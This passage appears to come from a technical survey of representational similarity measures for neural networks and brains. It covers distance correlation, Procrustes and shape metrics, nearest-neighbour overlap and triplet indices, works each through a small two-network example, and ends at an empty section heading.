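Distance correlation, which Székely and colleagues introduced in 2007, is closely related to representational similarity analysis. According to *ReSi*, it began as a way to test whether two random variables are statistically dependent. The calculation takes the unsquared Euclidean distances within each network, centres both tables by rows and columns, computes the cosine between them and takes the square root.

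Because the distances are not squared, the measure can detect nonlinear dependence. With unlimited data, distance correlation is zero only if the two sets of variables are independent. The network with the single column u₂ and the network with columns u₁ and u₃ have a linear CKA of 0 but a distance correlation of 0.53. Unlike RBF CKA, distance correlation has no bandwidth to choose. It barely separates A from B, which score 0.998.

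### Dependent distances and significance tests

An RDM for 100 inputs has 4,950 distinct distances, all computed from the same 100 rows of activations, so an unusual response to one input changes 99 distances. A standard significance test for a correlation would treat the 4,950 distances as independent observations, so it would count a correlation of just 0.03 as significant at the 5% level.

Researchers commonly avoid this with a randomization test, which Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe. The test repeatedly shuffles the input labels of one RDM, moving whole rows and columns together, and recomputes the correlation after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the original.

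For A and B, the standard test on six distances gives a p-value of about 0.0006, but the randomization test gives 1/3, because eight of the 24 possible orders of the four inputs give a correlation at least as high as the observed one. Four of the orders leave the rectangle's distances unchanged, so even a perfect match would give 1/6, and these four inputs are too few for a significant result.

The randomization test checks only whether two RDMs are related. To decide which of two models fits brain data better, a researcher could compare the models' scores across subjects with a t-test. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that such a test accounts for variation between subjects but does not justify conclusions about new stimuli. The paper proposes a bootstrap that resamples both subjects and stimuli to account for variation in each.

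Dependence between distances also makes the comparison less efficient. Diedrichsen and colleagues calculate that, if the patterns contain only independent noise of equal variance, two squared distances have a correlation of 0.25 if they share an input and 0 if they don't. The differences x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₃ share half of their variance, so their correlation is 0.5 and the correlation between their squares is 0.5² = 0.25. As a result, noise tends to move all distances up or down together. With 40 conditions, this common movement has 40 times the variance of most other patterns of error, yet an ordinary cosine weights all these patterns equally.

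Their remedy is to whiten the distances, which gives less weight to the noisier patterns. If d and m are the two lists of distances and V is the covariance matrix of the errors, the whitened cosine is

dᵀV⁻¹m / √(dᵀV⁻¹d · mᵀV⁻¹m)

With ordinary squared distances and independent, equal noise, this is exactly linear CKA. In the two-network example, the inner product of the lists for A and B is 362, with 266.7 from their means and 95.3 from the deviations. With four inputs, whitening divides the part from the means by four and, in this case, leaves the rest unchanged, which gives 162. The same calculation for each list with itself gives 164, so the similarity is 162/164, or 81/82.

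Diedrichsen and colleagues tested whitening on data simulated from the designs of three fMRI experiments, two on finger movements and one on 92 images. With whitening, they identified the model that had generated the data substantially more often than without it, and in many cases almost as often as is theoretically possible. The advantage grew with the number of conditions and held under moderate departures from normally distributed noise. They therefore see no reason to use the unwhitened versions. But they tested the choice between models of noisy recordings, so their results give less reason to prefer whitening when both systems are noise-free networks.

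Whitened cosines also tend to be close to 1 for most models, because any model that separates the conditions receives some credit. Diedrichsen and colleagues suggest comparing each score with that of a null model that places all conditions equally far apart. For the four inputs, a network with columns u₁, u₂ and u₃ is such a model, and its linear CKA with A is 0.64. The score of 0.99 between A and B should therefore be compared with 0.64 instead of 0.

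## Procrustes distance and shape metrics

Procrustes distance rotates one network's activations onto the other's and measures how far apart the two representations of each input remain. RSA and CKA, by contrast, avoid matching neurons by comparing relations between inputs. Procrustes distance comes from the statistics of shape. Harvey and colleagues recount that David Kendall defined the shape of a set of landmark points as what remains after ignoring their position, orientation and overall size. For neural networks, the landmarks are the n inputs, and the comparison also ignores reflections because swapping two neurons reflects activation space.

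### Finding the best rotation

Let X and Y be centred activation matrices with p columns each. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that minimizes ‖X − YQ‖_F, the square root of the summed squared distances between matching rows. Schönemann published the solution in the 1960s:

1. Expand the square: ‖X − YQ‖²_F = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2 tr(XᵀYQ). A rotation leaves the size of Y unchanged, so only the last term depends on Q.
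2. Write the singular value decomposition XᵀY = LΣRᵀ. Moving L to the end of the trace gives tr(XᵀYQ) = tr(ΣRᵀQL).
3. RᵀQL is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal and none of its entries exceeds 1. The trace is therefore at most the sum of the singular values.
4. The choice Q = RLᵀ turns RᵀQL into the identity matrix and reaches this maximum.

The Procrustes distance d is what remains:

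d(X, Y)² = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

The Procrustes distance depends only on the Frobenius norms of X and Y and the nuclear norm of XᵀY, so computing it does not require finding Q, the orthogonal matrix that best aligns them.

In the two-network example, AᵀB has a 9 in its first entry and zeros elsewhere, so its nuclear norm is 9. Both networks have a squared size of 10, so d² = 10 + 10 − 18 = 2 and the distance is about 1.41. B achieves this minimum without any rotation. Inputs 1 and 2 coincide in the two networks, and inputs 3 and 4 each lie one unit from their counterparts.

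### The angle and normalized Bures similarity

Doubling all activations in both networks doubles the Procrustes distance. The angular form removes this dependence on scale:

θ(X, Y) = arccos( ‖XᵀY‖_* / (‖X‖_F ‖Y‖_F) )

The fraction is the normalized Bures similarity (NBS), which lies between 0 and 1. For A and B, NBS is 9/10 = 0.9 and the angle is about 26 degrees. Scaling both matrices to size one before measuring the Euclidean distance gives d² = 2 − 2 × NBS, here 0.2. These forms always rank pairs of networks in the same order, but their values differ. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, also convert the angle θ, in radians, into a score of 1 − 2θ/π, which is 0.71 for A and B. A reported "Procrustes similarity" is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

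Researchers originally defined NBS without any rotation, as a comparison of the centred Gram matrices K and L:

NBS = tr[(K^½ L K^½)^½] / √(tr K · tr L)

Here K^½ is the matrix whose square is K. Harvey and colleagues prove that this is the same quantity. The nonzero eigenvalues of K^½LK^½ are the squared singular values of XᵀY, so the sum of their square roots is the nuclear norm, and tr K equals ‖X‖²_F. The numerator is called the fidelity in quantum information theory, where it measures how hard two quantum states are to tell apart. Harvey and colleagues divide similarity measures into those that align neurons and those that compare relations between inputs, and Procrustes distance therefore belongs to both groups. It is zero exactly when the two networks have the same Euclidean distances between all pairs of inputs.

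The derivation assumed layers of equal width. If Y has more columns than X, one can add columns of zeros to X, which changes none of the distances between inputs, and then rotate in the larger space. The nuclear-norm formula gives the same answer without the padding. One can instead project the wider layer onto its largest principal components, but this discards variance. For example, with padding, a network with the single column 3u₁ is at distance 1 from A, because A's second neuron has no counterpart. Projecting A onto one component removes that neuron and reduces the distance to 0.

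### What makes a distance a metric

Williams and colleagues place Procrustes distance in a larger family, the generalized shape metrics. To define one, a researcher chooses a group G of allowed alignments and takes the smallest distance ‖X − YT‖_F over all T in G. In addition to the group conditions, every alignment must preserve distances, so each T has to be an orthogonal transformation. Under these conditions, d is a metric:

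- d(X, Y) is zero exactly when an allowed alignment turns Y into X.
- d(X, Y) = d(Y, X).
- d(X, Z) ≤ d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z), the triangle inequality.

The triangle inequality has a short proof. Let T be the best alignment of Y with X, and S the best alignment of Z with Y. Then

‖X − ZST‖ ≤ ‖X − YT‖ + ‖YT − ZST‖ = ‖X − YT‖ + ‖Y − ZS‖ = d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z)

The first equality holds because T preserves distances, and the proof would fail here if T could shrink or stretch the activations. ST also belongs to the group, so the best alignment of Z with X does at least as well as ST. The angular form is a metric under the same conditions.

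Many researchers instead subtract a similarity score from one and treat the result as a distance. If three networks with one neuron each have activations u₁, (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and u₂, the NBS is 0.71 between the second network and each of the others, and 0 between the first and third.

| Pair | 1 − NBS | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.29 | 45° |
| Second and third | 0.29 | 45° |
| First and third | 1.00 | 90° |

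With 1 − NBS, the direct distance between the first and third networks is 1, but the route through the second is only 0.59 long. A clustering algorithm that groups each network with everything within 0.3 of it would put all three together, even though the first and third are as far apart as the measure allows. These distances also cannot be drawn on a map, because two points that are each 0.29 from a third cannot be 1 apart. The angles can be drawn exactly, as distances between three points on a straight line.

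Such violations occur in real data. Williams and colleagues examined 48 regions of the mouse brain and found that 17 of the 1,128 pairs violated the triangle inequality under 1 − NBS and 14 under RSA with Spearman correlation. Among 100,000 randomly sampled pairs of artificial networks, 10,128 violated it under 1 − NBS. The inequality fails more often when a collection contains many networks that are close to each other. In hierarchical clustering of the brain regions, omitting the arccosine produced a tree only about 85% similar to the tree based on angles, though the data alone cannot establish which tree is better.

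The arccosine also turns mean canonical correlation and CKA into metrics. For A and B, angular CKA is about 9 degrees, compared with 26 degrees for the Procrustes angle. In *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022) point out that a function can satisfy the three properties without being a useful distance, for example by returning 0 for equivalent representations and 1 for all others. They also require the distance between two representations to equal the length of the shortest path between them. Angular CKA meets this condition because scaled Gram matrices lie on a sphere, and the angle between them is the length of an arc. This let the researchers treat the layers of an image classifier as steps on a path from the pixels to the labels. Wide and deep networks differed in both the length and the direction of their steps.

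### A dial between Procrustes and CCA

Stretching maps cannot belong to the group, but a researcher can remove differences in stretch before the alignment. Williams and colleagues do this with partial whitening, the adjustable shrinking of long directions mentioned earlier. It multiplies the centred activations by a matrix:

X_α = X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−½))

Aligning the results by rotation gives the following scores for A and B:

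| α | Lengths of the two columns | Cosine after alignment | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 1 | 0.9 | 26° |
| 0.5 | 2 and 1 | 0.8 | 37° |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 60° |

The first row is NBS and the last is the mean canonical correlation. Values of α in between give canonical correlations with a ridge penalty. In practice, α usually has to be above zero because XᵀX often has no inverse or only an unstable one.

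At intermediate values of α, the score depends on the scale of the activations, because the first term grows with their size and the second does not. If both A and B had activations ten times as large, the score at α = 0.5 would be 0.89 instead of 0.8. Adding more inputs has a similar effect, since XᵀX is a sum over inputs. Two studies that use α = 0.5 are therefore comparable only if they normalize their activations in the same way.

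### Matching individual neurons

Smaller groups give stricter metrics. If G contains only the permutations, the metric is based on the best one-to-one pairing of neurons and is often called permutation Procrustes. Finding this pairing is a linear assignment problem, which Williams and colleagues solve with a standard algorithm in time proportional to p³ for layers of p neurons. Finding the best rotation takes time of the same order.

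For A and B, pairing the neurons in their existing order gives a distance of 1.41, equal to the Procrustes distance. When A is compared with a copy of itself rotated by 45 degrees, the Procrustes distance is 0, but the best pairing of neurons gives a distance of 2.42. Permutation Procrustes therefore places A closer to B than to its own rotated copy, even though a linear readout can recover A's label from the rotated copy and not from B. Whether this ordering is sensible depends on whether the neuron axes matter to the question.

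A one-to-one pairing requires layers of equal width, and padding would force some neurons to match a neuron that never responds. The soft matching distance of Khosla and Williams avoids this by letting neurons share partners. Each of the p₁ neurons in the first layer receives a weight of 1/p₁, and each of the p₂ neurons in the second a weight of 1/p₂. A transport plan then states how much weight P_ij moves from neuron i to neuron j:

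d_soft² = min over P of Σᵢ Σⱼ P_ij ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²

The entries of the transport plan P cannot be negative, and each row and column must sum to the corresponding neuron's weight. When the two layers have the same number of neurons, the best plan matches them one to one. The resulting measure is a Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another, and it satisfies the triangle inequality.

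The weights make the measure sensitive to how common each kind of neuron is. A layer that contains every neuron of A twice has a soft matching distance of 0 from A. If the layer instead contains neuron 1 once and neuron 2 twice, a sixth of the total weight has to move from 3u₁ to u₂ at a squared distance of 10, so the soft matching distance is √(10/6), or about 1.29. Yet the network with this larger layer could compute the same function. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends this approach to whole networks by finding soft matches between layers and between their neurons at the same time.

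For convolutional layers, Williams and colleagues allow any rotation or reflection of the filters but only shifts of the grid positions, so that alignment cannot scramble the spatial layout. The best shifts were usually close to zero. Fixing them at zero makes the computation much faster and reduces the method to ordinary Procrustes, with each grid position as a separate row of the activation matrix.

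### Mapping thousands of networks

A true metric lets researchers treat each network as a point and study a whole collection at once. Williams and colleagues tried this on two public datasets. The first contains recordings from 48 mouse brain regions during 1,600 frames of a film, reduced to 100 principal components per region. The second, NAS-Bench-101, contains more than 423,000 network architectures. They took 2,000 of these networks and compared them at five layers.

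One study computed the Procrustes angle between all pairs of networks and used multidimensional scaling, which arranges points so that their ordinary distances match a given table as closely as possible. About 20 dimensions were enough for a good match. With sufficiently many dimensions, 95% of the distances were off by at most about 5% for the brain regions and 10% for the artificial networks. Two dimensions, the usual choice for a plot, distorted the distances badly, so clusters in a two-dimensional map of networks need checking against the original distances.

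The positions of the points matched the known anatomy of the mouse brain. Cortical regions separated from subcortical ones, and the layers of a single visual area lay close together. A regression could also predict a region's place in the anatomical hierarchy from the position of its point. The distances were calculated without anatomical information, so this agreement is independent evidence that they reflect real properties of the regions.

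Among the artificial networks, pairs that were close at one layer tended to be close at the other four. Regressions on the positions predicted test accuracy moderately well, even at the first layer, which has the same architecture in every network. Williams and colleagues infer that the first layers differ only because they receive different gradients from the later layers during training. However, the networks' later layers differ in architecture, so the regressions may be relying on traces of that architecture in the first layer rather than on anything there that makes a network accurate.

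### How Procrustes distance relates to CKA

Both NBS and linear CKA equal 1 exactly when the centred Gram matrices are the same up to a scaling factor. Below 1 they can differ, because CKA depends on squared variances while NBS depends on the variances themselves. Harvey and colleagues call the relationship rather loose and do not expect the two measures to be interchangeable in practice.

Cloos and colleagues tested which combinations of CKA and angular Procrustes scores are possible. They compared artificial datasets with recordings from the frontal eye field of monkeys, a brain area involved in eye movements, and adjusted the artificial datasets by gradient descent to reach chosen pairs of scores. A high Procrustes score always came with a high CKA score, but a high CKA score could come with a much lower Procrustes score.

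*Contravariance Theory* seems to contradict this, since it proves that linear CKA close to 1 forces a small Procrustes error once the overall scale is adjusted. The two results are compatible because "close to 1" depends on the size of the layers. A lemma in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) makes this explicit. For two layers of p neurons and n inputs, it bounds the squared Procrustes distance by √m · ‖K − L‖_F, where m is the smaller of 2p and n. If we scale the activations so that both Gram matrices have a Frobenius norm of one, then ‖K − L‖²_F = 2(1 − CKA), and the bound becomes

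d² ≤ √(2m(1 − CKA))

For A and B, the bound is 0.31 and the true value is 0.22. In wide layers, the bound can be large even when CKA is nearly 1. Suppose two layers of 512 neurons share one component with a squared singular value of 511, and each layer's other 511 components have a squared singular value of 1 and are unrelated to the other layer's. With at least 1,024 inputs, CKA is 0.998 but NBS is only 0.5. The bound on the squared distance is 2.00 and the actual value is 1.998, so the dependence on width is not just a weakness of the proof. *When Embedding Models Meet* gives a similar bound, in which the alignment error shrinks only with the square root of the error in the inner products.

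The relationship that Cloos and colleagues found also has limits, because a high NBS does not guarantee a high CKA. Take one layer of 100 uncorrelated neurons, each with a variance of 1, and a second layer with the same 100 neurons plus another uncorrelated one with a variance of 20. Their NBS is 0.91, but their CKA is only 0.45. In wider layers, the same construction can bring NBS arbitrarily close to 1 without raising CKA. A small Procrustes distance forces the Gram matrices to be close, but CKA depends on their difference relative to their Frobenius norms. When many directions share the variance, a Gram matrix's Frobenius norm is small relative to its trace, so even a small difference can lower CKA substantially.

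The participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² for the eigenvalues λᵢ of the Gram matrix, measures how many directions share the variance. It is 1.2 for network A and 100 for the layer of 100 equal neurons. High Procrustes similarity guarantees high CKA if the square root of this ratio is small compared with 1/(1 − NBS) for at least one of the networks. The recordings that Cloos and colleagues used may well meet this condition, but they tested the relationship only on that dataset, so it may not hold for others. Conversely, high CKA guarantees high Procrustes similarity only if 1 − CKA is small compared with 1/m or the variance is spread out enough to compensate.

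Harvey and Lipshutz (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that Procrustes distance sets an upper limit on the distance between the optimal linear readouts of two networks. A small Procrustes distance therefore implies similar readouts, and the converse holds for representations with a low participation ratio.

### Noise, dynamics and curved spaces

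Shape metrics usually treat a network's response to an input as fixed. If responses vary from trial to trial, comparing only their averages gives a distance of zero between two systems with the same averages but very different noise. Stochastic versions of the framework account for this variability. For systems that change over time, other methods test whether a reversible map can turn one system's rule for moving between states into the other's. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino note that such a map need not preserve distances, so two systems can count as equivalent despite different geometry. Their own measure for curved spaces, metric similarity analysis (2026), compares how two networks stretch small changes to the same input. If one network stretches a direction three times as much as the other, and they agree on all other directions, the distance at that input is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. Averaging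 over inputs gives a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. The measure distinguished networks given "rich" training, which substantially changes the hidden features, from networks given "lazy" training, which barely changes them. These two regimes are known to produce different computations, but common measures rated the two kinds of network as highly similar.

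## Nearest-neighbour measures

CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance all depend on the distances between all pairs of inputs. Nearest-neighbour measures use much less information. They find the few inputs closest to each input in one network and count how many are also among the closest in the other. Two networks can therefore get a perfect score even if they arrange distant groups of inputs quite differently.

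### Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap

The most common version has one parameter, the number of neighbours k:

1. Scale each row of both activation matrices to length one. Many studies also clip extreme activations first.
2. For each input i, find the k other inputs whose rows have the largest inner products with row i. This gives a set N_X(i) in the first network and N_Y(i) in the second. Because all rows have length one, these are also the k inputs at the smallest Euclidean distance.
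3. Count the inputs that belong to both sets and divide by k.
4. Average the result over all n inputs.

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

"Mutual" means that the two networks share the neighbour, not that two inputs are each other's neighbours.

In the two-network example, all rows already have the same length. In network A, input 2 is at distance 1 from input 1, input 3 at distance 3 and input 4 at distance 3.16. In network B, inputs 3 and 4 swap positions. Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap at k = 1 is 1.0. At k = 2, input 1 has the neighbours {2, 3} in A and {2, 4} in B. The other inputs follow the same pattern, so the overlap is 0.5. At k = 3, every set contains all the other inputs, so any two networks score 1.0.

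The choice of k thus sets the scale of the comparison. At k = 1, only the short sides of the rectangle matter, and at k = 2 the long sides and diagonals matter too. The network with columns 3u₃ and u₂ has an overlap with A of 0 at k = 1 and 0.5 at k = 2. B's overlap with A is 1 at k = 1 and 0.5 at k = 2, so the two networks are equally similar to A at k = 2 but have the lowest and highest possible scores at k = 1. B's perfect score at k = 1 also does not reflect the difference in linear readout between A and B.

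### Invariances and chance level

The overlap stays the same under rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and any other distortion, linear or not, that preserves each input's set of k neighbours. Multiplying neuron 2 of network A by 2.9 turns the 3-by-1 rectangle into one of 3 by 2.9. Each input keeps its neighbours in the same order, so the overlap with the original is 1.0 at every k, although linear CKA falls to 0.80. A slightly larger factor, 3.1, makes the short side the longer one, and the overlap at k = 1 drops from 1.0 to 0.

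Klabunde and colleagues note that other invariances depend on how the researcher measures closeness. With cosine similarity, as in RSA, the lengths of the rows don't matter but the origin does. With Euclidean distance and no scaling in step 1, the lengths matter and the origin doesn't.

Unrelated representations have an expected overlap of k/(n − 1), as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. An input's k neighbours in the second network come from the n − 1 other inputs, so each of its neighbours in the first network has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among them. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, this is 0.0098, regardless of layer width. With only four inputs, the chance level is 1/3 at k = 1 and 2/3 at k = 2, so the overlap of 0.5 between A and B at k = 2 is below chance.

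### Jaccard, rank similarity, second-order cosine and CKNNA

Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared neighbours by the size of the two sets combined:

Jᵢ = |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / |N_X(i) ∪ N_Y(i)|

If two sets share a fraction o of their k neighbours, then Jᵢ = o/(2 − o). The overlap of 0.5 for A and B at k = 2 therefore becomes a Jaccard score of 1/3. For a single input, the two scores always rank pairs of networks in the same order, but the Jaccard score is lower when the sets partly overlap.

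Neither score depends on the order of the neighbours within a set. Rank similarity does. Let r(j) be the rank of input j among the neighbours of input i in the first network, and r′(j) its rank in the second. Each shared neighbour then adds

2 / [(1 + |r(j) − r′(j)|) · (r(j) + r′(j))]

The first factor of the denominator penalizes a difference in rank, and the second gives more weight to close neighbours. An input that ranks first in both networks adds 1, and one that ranks second in both adds 1/2. Identical lists total 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. At k = 2, A and B share only the first neighbour, so their total is 1 out of a possible 1.5.

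Second-order cosine similarity, which *ReSi* credits to a 2016 study of how language changes over time, brings back the size of the similarities. For input i, it takes every input that is among the k nearest in at least one of the networks. It lists their cosine similarities to i in each network and computes the cosine between the two lists:

cᵢ = cos(S_i,U , S′_i,U), with U = N_X(i) ∪ N_Y(i)

Here S and S′ are the networks' tables of cosine similarities. For k = 2, input 1's lists of similarities to inputs 2, 3 and 4 are (0.8, −0.8, −1) in A and (0.8, −1, −0.8) in B. The cosine between these lists is 0.98, close to the linear CKA of 0.99, because swapping −0.8 and −1 barely changes the list.

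Centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA) restricts CKA to shared neighbours. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, write it with a mask M, where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if j is a neighbour of i in both networks and 0 otherwise:

CKNNA = HSIC(K ⊙ M, L ⊙ M) / √(HSIC(K ⊙ M, K ⊙ M) · HSIC(L ⊙ M, L ⊙ M))

The symbol ⊙ denotes entrywise multiplication, so the mask sets all other entries of the Gram matrices to zero. With this formula, A and B score 1 at k = 2, because their inner products with the one shared neighbour are equal. The neighbours that differ do not affect the score. If each term under the square root is instead masked with its own network's k neighbours, the differing neighbours lower the score to 0.38.

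### Neighbours in vision and language models

Nearest-neighbour overlap became popular after Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which proposes that capable networks are converging on a shared representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. To compare vision models with language models, they ran the vision models on images from Wikipedia and the language models on the captions, so that row i of each activation matrix came from the same image–caption pair.

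Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models with more overlap also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. CLIP, a vision model that learns by matching images with text, shared even more neighbours with language models, but fewer after researchers fine-tuned it to classify images. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks shared more neighbours with one another.

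The choice of measure affected this result. CKA had shown only a weak trend, as Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Gröger and colleagues later found that the trend in neighbour overlap remained after correcting for chance, while the trends in CKA and other global measures largely disappeared.

The highest overlap between vision and language models was only about 0.16. This is about 16 times the chance level, but it means that, on average, fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Huh and colleagues left open whether the shortfall from full overlap is noise or a real difference between the models.

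Koepke and colleagues argue that even this agreement is coarse, because 1,024 inputs sample the domain too thinly. If the probe set contains only a few cars, a car's nearest neighbours are likely to be those cars in both networks, because nothing closer is available. With many cars, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make for a language model, so the neighbours no longer match even though both are reasonable.

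To test this, they kept the 1,024 query pairs and drew the neighbours from larger collections. In a collection of a million pairs, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in the vision model DINOv2, and from 0.50 to 0.76 in the language model OpenLLaMA. The overlap between the two models fell:

| Candidate neighbours | Overlap, k = 1 | Overlap, k = 10 |
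|---|---|---|
| 1,024 Wikipedia pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million web pairs | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The larger collection comes from a different source, so density is not the only thing that changed, but the overlap between models of the same modality stayed stable under the same expansion. This suggests that the fall reflects a difference between vision and language. The overlap between vision and language was also stable when k was kept at one hundredth of the collection's size. Vision and language models therefore seem to agree on broad groups of inputs but much less on the order within them. An overlap of 0.008 is still far above chance, but identical representations would agree at every scale.

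To save computation, researchers often split a large probe set into batches and average the overlaps. This introduces error because each batch samples the domain more thinly than the full set. Soares and colleagues found that the error levelled off instead of shrinking as they added batches.

Koepke and colleagues also report that the trend with language ability levels off for recent models, and that richer captions do not produce fine-grained agreement. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds instead that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. The two studies disagree less about the level of alignment, since the second also finds that vision and language models agree with each other much less than models of the same modality do. Scores on one probe set can therefore rise while a large difference between vision and language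 models persists.

### Duplicates and hubs

Near-duplicates can raise the score without giving much information about the networks. If every photograph in the probe set had ten slightly cropped copies, those copies would be its ten nearest neighbours in almost any two vision models. Koepke and colleagues therefore removed near-duplicates from their large collections. Exact ties cause a different problem because they can make the set of k nearest neighbours non-unique.

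A hub is an input that appears in the neighbour lists of many others. A single input that appeared in every list in both networks would by itself raise the overlap at k = 10 to at least about 0.1. This is more than half of the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues found, so it is worth checking whether a few inputs supply most of the matches.

Hubs can also lower the score. Soares and colleagues took 1,000 random points and moved 20 of them far away in random directions. The overlap with the original neighbours fell almost to zero, although 98% of the points had not moved. They trace this to finding neighbours by raw inner products. A very long row has a large inner product with every row on the same side of the origin, so each input had large inner products with about half of the 20 outliers, enough to fill its list of ten nearest neighbours. Scaling the rows to length one prevents this failure.

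### Triplets and quadruplets

Soares and colleagues avoid choosing k by comparing the order of distances at all scales. Their triplet similarity index is based on whether input i is closer to input j than to input l. The score is the share of all such comparisons that give the same result in both networks. The quadruplet index is based on whether two inputs are closer together than two others.

For input 1, networks A and B agree that input 2 is closer than inputs 3 and 4, but disagree about which of those two is closer. Their triplet index is therefore 2/3. The quadruplet index is uninformative here, because opposite sides of a rectangle are equally long and every comparison is a tie. The next table compares network A with three others:

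| Compared with A | Overlap, k = 1 | Overlap, k = 2 | Triplet index | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Columns 3u₃ and u₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| A with neuron 2 multiplied by 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

Without ties, the triplet index is 1 exactly when the nearest-neighbour overlap is 1 for every k from 1 to n − 2. The overlap at a single k can miss changes at other scales. Suppose the inputs form three tight clusters of k + 1 points each. Moving the third cluster from beside the first to beside the second leaves the overlap at 1, because every input keeps the same k nearest neighbours. Shuffling points within a cluster also leaves the overlap at 1, and it barely affects CKA if the clusters are far apart. The triplet index falls in both cases.

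The triplet index also misses some changes, because it never compares distances that start from different inputs. Soares and colleagues place four points on a line at 0, 1, D and D + 2, where D is large, and then move the last one to D + 1. Each point's neighbours stay in the same order, so the triplet index remains 1. The quadruplet index drops to 1/3, because the distance between the last two points is no longer larger than the distance between the first two.

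If there are no ties, two unrelated representations have an expected score of 1/2 on either index, whatever the number of inputs or neurons. This makes scores easier to compare across studies, but also compresses them into the upper half of the scale. For example, a score of 0.57 means that 57% of comparisons agree, which is 14% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Estimating a score takes little computation, since about 18,400 random triplets give an error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability, even for a probe set of millions of inputs.

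Soares and colleagues tested the indices on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. During training, a network's similarity to its own final state rose from near 0.5 to 1, while its similarity to the final state of a network with another random seed also rose but stayed below 1. When used to compare images with their labels in three CLIP models, both indices rose steadily with the models' accuracy. CKA fell for the largest model, which also has wider representations, so the CKA score may partly reflect width.

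In a small probe set, agreement on the order of distances only weakly constrains the distances themselves, as the stretched version of A shows. The constraint becomes much stronger with more inputs. Soares and colleagues cite a 2014 result that, under suitable conditions, the complete order of distances determines the arrangement of the points up to rotation, reflection, shift and scale as the number of points grows without limit. This result requires agreement on the complete order, and an overlap of 0.16 among ten neighbours leaves most of the order unspecified. Networks can therefore share some neighbours and still differ greatly in their distances.

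### Shared neighbours with different distances

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues tested whether the convergence of vision and language models extends to distances. They argue that earlier comparisons changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on it. They therefore compared local and global structure, each with and without distances.

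A global counterpart to neighbour overlap uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the fraction of links that the two networks' trees share. The trees for A and B both link inputs 1 and 2 and inputs 3 and 4, but their third links join different pairs, so the score is 2/3.

To include distances, You and colleagues multiply each shared neighbour or link by a weight:

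w = exp(−|ln d − ln d′| / τ)

Here d and d′ are the two networks' distances, each divided by a typical large distance in its own network. When τ is smaller, the distances must agree more closely to get a high weight. If they differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01.

They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, with k = 10 and a correction for chance. Larger models generally agreed more on both neighbours and tree links, and all 204 pairs of models were significantly above chance. The weights then reduced the scores by similar amounts at both scales:

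| Required agreement | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter requirement must lower the scores, so a more informative test is whether larger models still agree more. For neighbour overlap, the average rank correlation with language-model size was 0.91 without weights, 0.38 at τ = 0.1 and 0.29 at the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001. The correlation with vision-model size fell less, from 0.76 to 0.71 and then 0.36. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related much more than on how far apart they are. They found the same pattern with cosine similarities instead of distances, and in 143 pairs of video and language models.

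The evidence is better for moderate values of τ than for strict ones. At τ = 0.0001, less than 0.3% of the original score remains, so a few nearly equal distances may decide the ranking, and noise alone could weaken the trend. The global result also partly depends on the local one. If all distances are different, the minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree's links. This overlap may partly explain why the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs. You et al. note that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

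The tree connects this work with topological measures, which compare how inputs join into groups, loops and cavities as the distance threshold for linking them grows. Representation topology divergence, for example, scores differences in this structure across all thresholds and, unlike the tree overlap, accounts for the distances at which groups merge. Topological measures can detect that one network separates inputs into clusters that another network joins, but they can miss smooth distortions that leave these connections in place.

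## Sample size, noise and the chance level of a score

The chance level of neighbour overlap depends only on k and the number of inputs. For most other measures, it also depends on the layers being compared, and with wide layers and few inputs it can be so high that two unrelated networks look nearly identical.

### How unrelated networks reach a high score

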